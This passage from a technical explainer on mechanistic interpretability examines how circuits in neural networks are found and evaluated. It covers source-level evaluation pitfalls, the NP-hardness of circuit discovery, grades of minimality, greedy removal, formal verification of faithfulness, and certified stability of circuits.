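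Keeping every outgoing edge from a circuit's components, instead of only the circuit's own edges, can make a poor circuit look excellent. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges shared by all five conditions both ways. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% with only the shared edges and 85 percentage points higher with every outgoing edge from the same components. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

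Source-level evaluation also hides differences between circuits. Two circuits with no edges in common get the same score if their edges start from the same components, because the test restores the same connections for both. Each circuit would then seem to transfer perfectly to the other's prompts.

### Telling the three cases apart

The useful comparison is between two circuits from different conditions and two from repeated runs on the same condition. Without the repeated runs, a researcher cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the prompts. The outcomes we would expect are:

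| Reason the circuits differ | Repeated runs on one condition | Circuit run on the other condition's prompts | Intermediate values swapped between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Differ, but agree more as prompts are added | Works about as well as on its own | Answer follows the swapped value |
| Equivalent subgraphs | May still differ with unlimited prompts | Works about as well as on its own | Answer follows the swapped value |
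| Different mechanisms | Agree more than circuits from different conditions | Fails, ideally in both directions | Answer often does not follow |

Noise and equivalent subgraphs look alike in the last two columns, so telling them apart takes more data or more exact scores. In the four-component example, where either $a$ or $b$ supplies the full 10 points, adding prompts would not favour one over the other. Real results can also mix the cases, and Bayat Makou and colleagues find direct support for both noise and equivalent subgraphs in their circuits.

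Successful transfer also does not show whether the model has several independent routes to the answer. Two circuits may each work because they take different routes or because they include different parts of the same route. Distinguishing these cases would require ablating the circuits in the full model, separately and together. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their experiments do not settle the question.

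## What search algorithms can and cannot guarantee

ACDC and EAP-IG return a circuit without guaranteeing that it is the smallest one that passes the test or that it will pass on a new prompt. Testing every circuit would show whether a smaller one passes, but a model with $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ circuits. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years.

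A cleverer search could skip most of the subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* whether any such search can be both fast and always right. A search is conventionally considered fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Adolfi and colleagues studied networks made only of MLP layers, with single neurons as components. In their basic problem, we start with a network, one input and a size limit. We must find a circuit within that limit that gives the network's output on that input when we delete every other neuron, or report that none exists.

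This problem has been proved to be NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is fast, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved this.

The proof encodes a known hard problem as a neural network. In the clique problem, we look for $k$ people in a social network who are all friends with one another. The neural network has one neuron for each person and one for each friendship. A friendship neuron switches on only if the circuit includes the neurons for both friends, and the output switches on only if $k(k-1)/2$ friendship neurons are on, one for every pair among $k$ people. If the size limit leaves room for exactly that many friendship neurons and $k$ person neurons, a working circuit exists only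 if there are $k$ mutual friends. A fast algorithm for finding circuits would therefore also find cliques fast.

Other versions of the problem are easier, harder or unresolved:

| What the search must find | Result |
|---|---|
| A circuit within a size limit that works on a given input | NP-complete |
| A circuit within a size limit that works on every possible input | Complete for a class believed to be harder still |
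| A small set of neurons to patch so that given inputs produce a target output | NP-complete |
| The number of working circuits for a given input | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| A working circuit with one neuron known to be essential, for a given input | Fast method exists |
| A working circuit of any size that contains no smaller working circuit | Open |

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help, because no fast method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum unless the standard conjectures are false.

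These worst-case results rule out a fast method that succeeds on every network, but they do not show that any particular trained model is difficult to search. The clique networks were built only to make the search hard, and a trained model may have a structure that makes it easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Researchers can also translate the one-input problem into a standard kind of logic puzzle that existing solvers often handle well. The theorems also require the circuit to match a yes-or-no output exactly, while most studies accept an approximate match. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate matching for future work.

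Redundancy is one kind of structure that would help a search. If a model contains many working circuits, a search is more likely to find one, but the researcher must then choose among more competing explanations.

The results imply that, if the conjectures hold, no fast procedure such as ACDC can always find the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often returns something useful because it is well suited to the easier problem of finding a circuit in which at least one part is essential.

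### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate four grades of minimality. Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The output is the XOR ($\oplus$) of all six components. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is $x_2$. A circuit works if it gives $x_2$ for every input when the components outside it are set to 0.

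| Grade | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Smallest possible | No working circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The circuit of all six components is only quasi-minimal, because $v_1$ is essential but $v_6$ does nothing. (Hadad and colleagues use $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal.) The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ breaks if we remove any one component, but still works if we remove both $v_2$ and $v_3$.

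Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be unique. This network has five: $v_1$ alone, and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. The first shares no component with the other four.

Similarly, Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can meet the three criteria Wang and colleagues introduced with the IOI circuit (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) even when a smaller circuit also meets them.

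### Greedy removal

Greedy removal goes through the model's components once, removing each in turn and restoring it if the circuit is no longer faithful without it. ACDC does the same with edges.

A single pass can leave components that the circuit no longer needs. Suppose three components add 2, −1 and 9 to the output, for a total of 10, and the test allows an error of 1. Removing the first component gives 8, so it stays. Removing the second gives 11, so it goes. Removing the third would leave 2, so it stays. But now that the second component is gone, removing the first would give 9, which is within the allowed error.

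The exhaustive variant catches this by going through the list again until a whole pass removes nothing, so it always ends at a locally minimal circuit. A third procedure, binary search, removes a block from the start of the list, then a larger or smaller block depending on the result. It ends where removing one more component breaks the circuit.

| Procedure | Most tests needed for $n$ components | For 144 heads | Guarantee |
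|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | $\log_2 n$, rounded up | 8 | Returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One greedy pass | $n$ | 144 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated passes | $n(n+1)/2$ | 10,440 | Returns a locally minimal circuit |

For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, repeated passes could take about 528 million tests.

Both greedy versions can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network whose output is $u - v + w$, where all three components equal the input $x$, a number between 0 and 1:

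| Components kept | Output | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| $u, v, w$ | $x$ | Yes |
| $v, w$ | 0 | No |
| $u, w$ | $2x$ | No |
| $u, v$ | 0 | No |
| $w$ | $x$ | Yes |
| $u$ | $x$ | Yes |

Both versions return the whole network because no single removal passes the test, even though a circuit containing only $w$ or only $u$ would pass. This happens because one component counteracts the others, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Removing that component alone makes the output too large, and removing one of the components it offsets makes the output too small.

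### When greedy removal is enough

One pass of greedy removal is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit, one that contains no smaller faithful circuit, if the faithfulness test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the search kept a component $c$, but the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit without $c$. When the search tested removing $c$, everything in that smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the test would have passed and the search would have removed $c$.

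Ordinary faithfulness in language models is not monotonic. For example, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's refusal circuit became less faithful when they added its last 2,000 edges.

Hadad and colleagues show that a stricter test can be monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes when components are added. The test requires the circuit to match the model on every input in a range, whatever values the components outside the circuit take from inputs in a second range that includes the first. Adding a component then seems only to remove cases to check, because its own value was already among those allowed when it was outside the circuit.

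The argument also requires that whenever some components take their values from one allowed input and the rest from another, a single allowed input could produce the same combination. Real networks will rarely satisfy this exactly, and the example above does not. If we keep only $w$ and take $u$ and $v$ from another input $x'$, they cancel and the output is correct. Adding $u$ to the circuit changes the output to $2x - x'$, which is wrong.

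With a monotonic test, researchers can also search for the smallest circuit without trying every subset. A *blocking set* is a group of components whose removal breaks the full model. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and any smallest set that does so is a smallest faithful circuit.

In the earlier model $Y = 10\max(a,b) + 2c + d$, the clean output is 13, and we accept any circuit that outputs at least 11. Removing both $a$ and $b$ drops the output below 11, as does removing both $c$ and $d$, so a circuit needs at least one component from each pair. One from each is enough, which gives four smallest circuits. Proving that a circuit has the smallest possible size therefore does not prove that it is the only circuit of that size.

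Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. An incomplete list of blocking sets still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size if the test is monotonic. In some runs the greedy circuit matched that limit, but even this small network needed thousands of tests per image.

### Proving faithfulness over a range

Most faithfulness scores come from a sample of inputs, so they are weak evidence about other inputs. Hadad and colleagues use a proof instead. They join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then run a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The verifier calculates limits on the values each layer can take and, where those limits are too loose, splits the range into smaller pieces. The circuit passes if the verifier proves that the circuit's output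 never differs from the model's by more than a set tolerance.

The experiments covered four image models. The components are neurons in the digit classifier, which has layers of 13, 11 and 10 of them, and filters, which detect small visual patterns, in the other three models. For each circuit, greedy removal ran once with the ordinary test on three images and once with the verifier, which covered those images and every image within a small change to each pixel. In the classification tasks, the three images were of the same class. Both runs set removed components to zero.

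| Task | Components | Average size, ordinary test | Ordinary circuits that hold over the range | Average size, verifier | Time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

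The ordinary searches took less than a third of a second. All the circuits found with the verifier hold over the range because the search keeps any component whose removal would make the circuit fail the same test.

The certificate covers only a narrow range of inputs. For the digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. In the classification tasks, the test also requires only that the circuit's logit for the correct class stay within 2 of the model's, or within 5 for traffic signs. A circuit could pass and still give a different answer because another class's logit rose. A stricter test for the digits, which required the circuit to preserve at least half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, gave certified circuits of 12.0 neurons on average.

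A second certificate covers the patched values. It keeps the image fixed but lets the components outside the circuit take any values they would have on nearby images. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation and 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation passed this check. For photographs, the certified search took 90 minutes and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, too many for the circuit to explain much.

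Patching in values from a nearly identical image is also a much milder intervention than the patching in earlier sections. These values still carry almost all the information about the original, so components outside the circuit can still contribute much of what the model needs to produce its output. With a narrower range of patched values, the certified digit circuits shrank from 17.0 neurons to 11.3. In one run, which combined both certificates, the search removed every component and the empty circuit still passed.

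The method depends on verifiers, which don't yet scale to modern transformers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* adds that such work certifies how a model or circuit behaves but doesn't supply "a unique ground-truth circuit".

### Certifying that the circuit is stable

*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee about the search result. It concerns what happens to the circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it. Like the bootstrap, the method repeats the search on altered copies of the data:

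1. Delete each example independently with probability $d$.
2. Run any circuit search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
4. Certify a component as in the circuit if its true selection rate is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 95%, and as out if the rate of leaving it out is above $\tau$. A statistical test makes this decision for all components at once, with 99.9% confidence.
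5. Abstain on every other component, and leave those out of the circuit.

The guarantee rests on a simple observation. If two datasets differ by $r$ edits, a run deletes all the edited examples with probability $d^r$, and the search then receives identical data from both. The edits can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most $1 - d^r$. A rate above $\tau$ must stay above one half if $\tau - (1 - d^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives

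$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log d} \right\rfloor.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $d = 0.6$, the certificate covers one edit. With $d = 0.99$, it covers 59.

According to the paper, the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged" within this limit, but the proof guarantees only that a majority of runs will still select each component in the circuit. With $d = 0.6$, one edit could lower a component's selection rate from 96% to 56%. That would still be a majority, but the procedure would abstain and drop the component from the circuit.

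A high deletion rate also leaves the search with few prompts. The GPT-2 experiments used 100 prompts, so $d = 0.99$ leaves one prompt per run on average. About 37% of runs would have none, and the paper does not explain how those runs count.

For GPT-2 small, the base method was EAP-IG. Both methods reached a best accuracy of 100% on all three tasks, and the table shows the share of edges in each circuit at that accuracy.

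| Task | EAP-IG | Certified | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% | 9 |
| IOI with longer prompts | 20% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Greater-Than | 4% | 1.0% | 50 |

The researchers chose the certified settings for each task based on the results, which favours the certified circuits. Still, voting seems to remove many edges that the task doesn't require.

In ResNet-101, an image classifier, certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy with a third of the channels, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model only 7%. *Certified Circuits* interprets this as better generalisation, but a circuit that matched the model would also score about 7%. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so a network that answered "crocodile" to everything would score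 100% on the crocodile test.

The method takes little computing time when researchers can store a score for each example and re-average them for every vote. For ResNet-101, 1,000 votes took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary search. A search such as ACDC has no such scores to reuse because it tests edges in context, so it would have to run 1,000 times.

A search can select the same wrong components in every run. In the model $Y = 10\max(a,b) + 2c + d$, searching for the top two components by noising always returns $c$ and $d$, the worst pair, so the method would certify them with complete agreement. If a different search chose $a$ in half the runs and $b$ in the other half, the method would abstain on both, and the circuit would lack the function they share.

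Even a search with all of these guarantees can return the wrong circuit. In the earlier two-component model, where $b$ is active only when $a$ is off, greedy removal with zero ablation that tests $a$ first will remove $a$, because $b$ then becomes active. This leaves $b$ alone, which is faithful on every possible input. No working circuit is smaller, and the same search returns $b$ again on any set of clean prompts. Yet $a$ alone would pass just as well, and the intact model never uses $b$.
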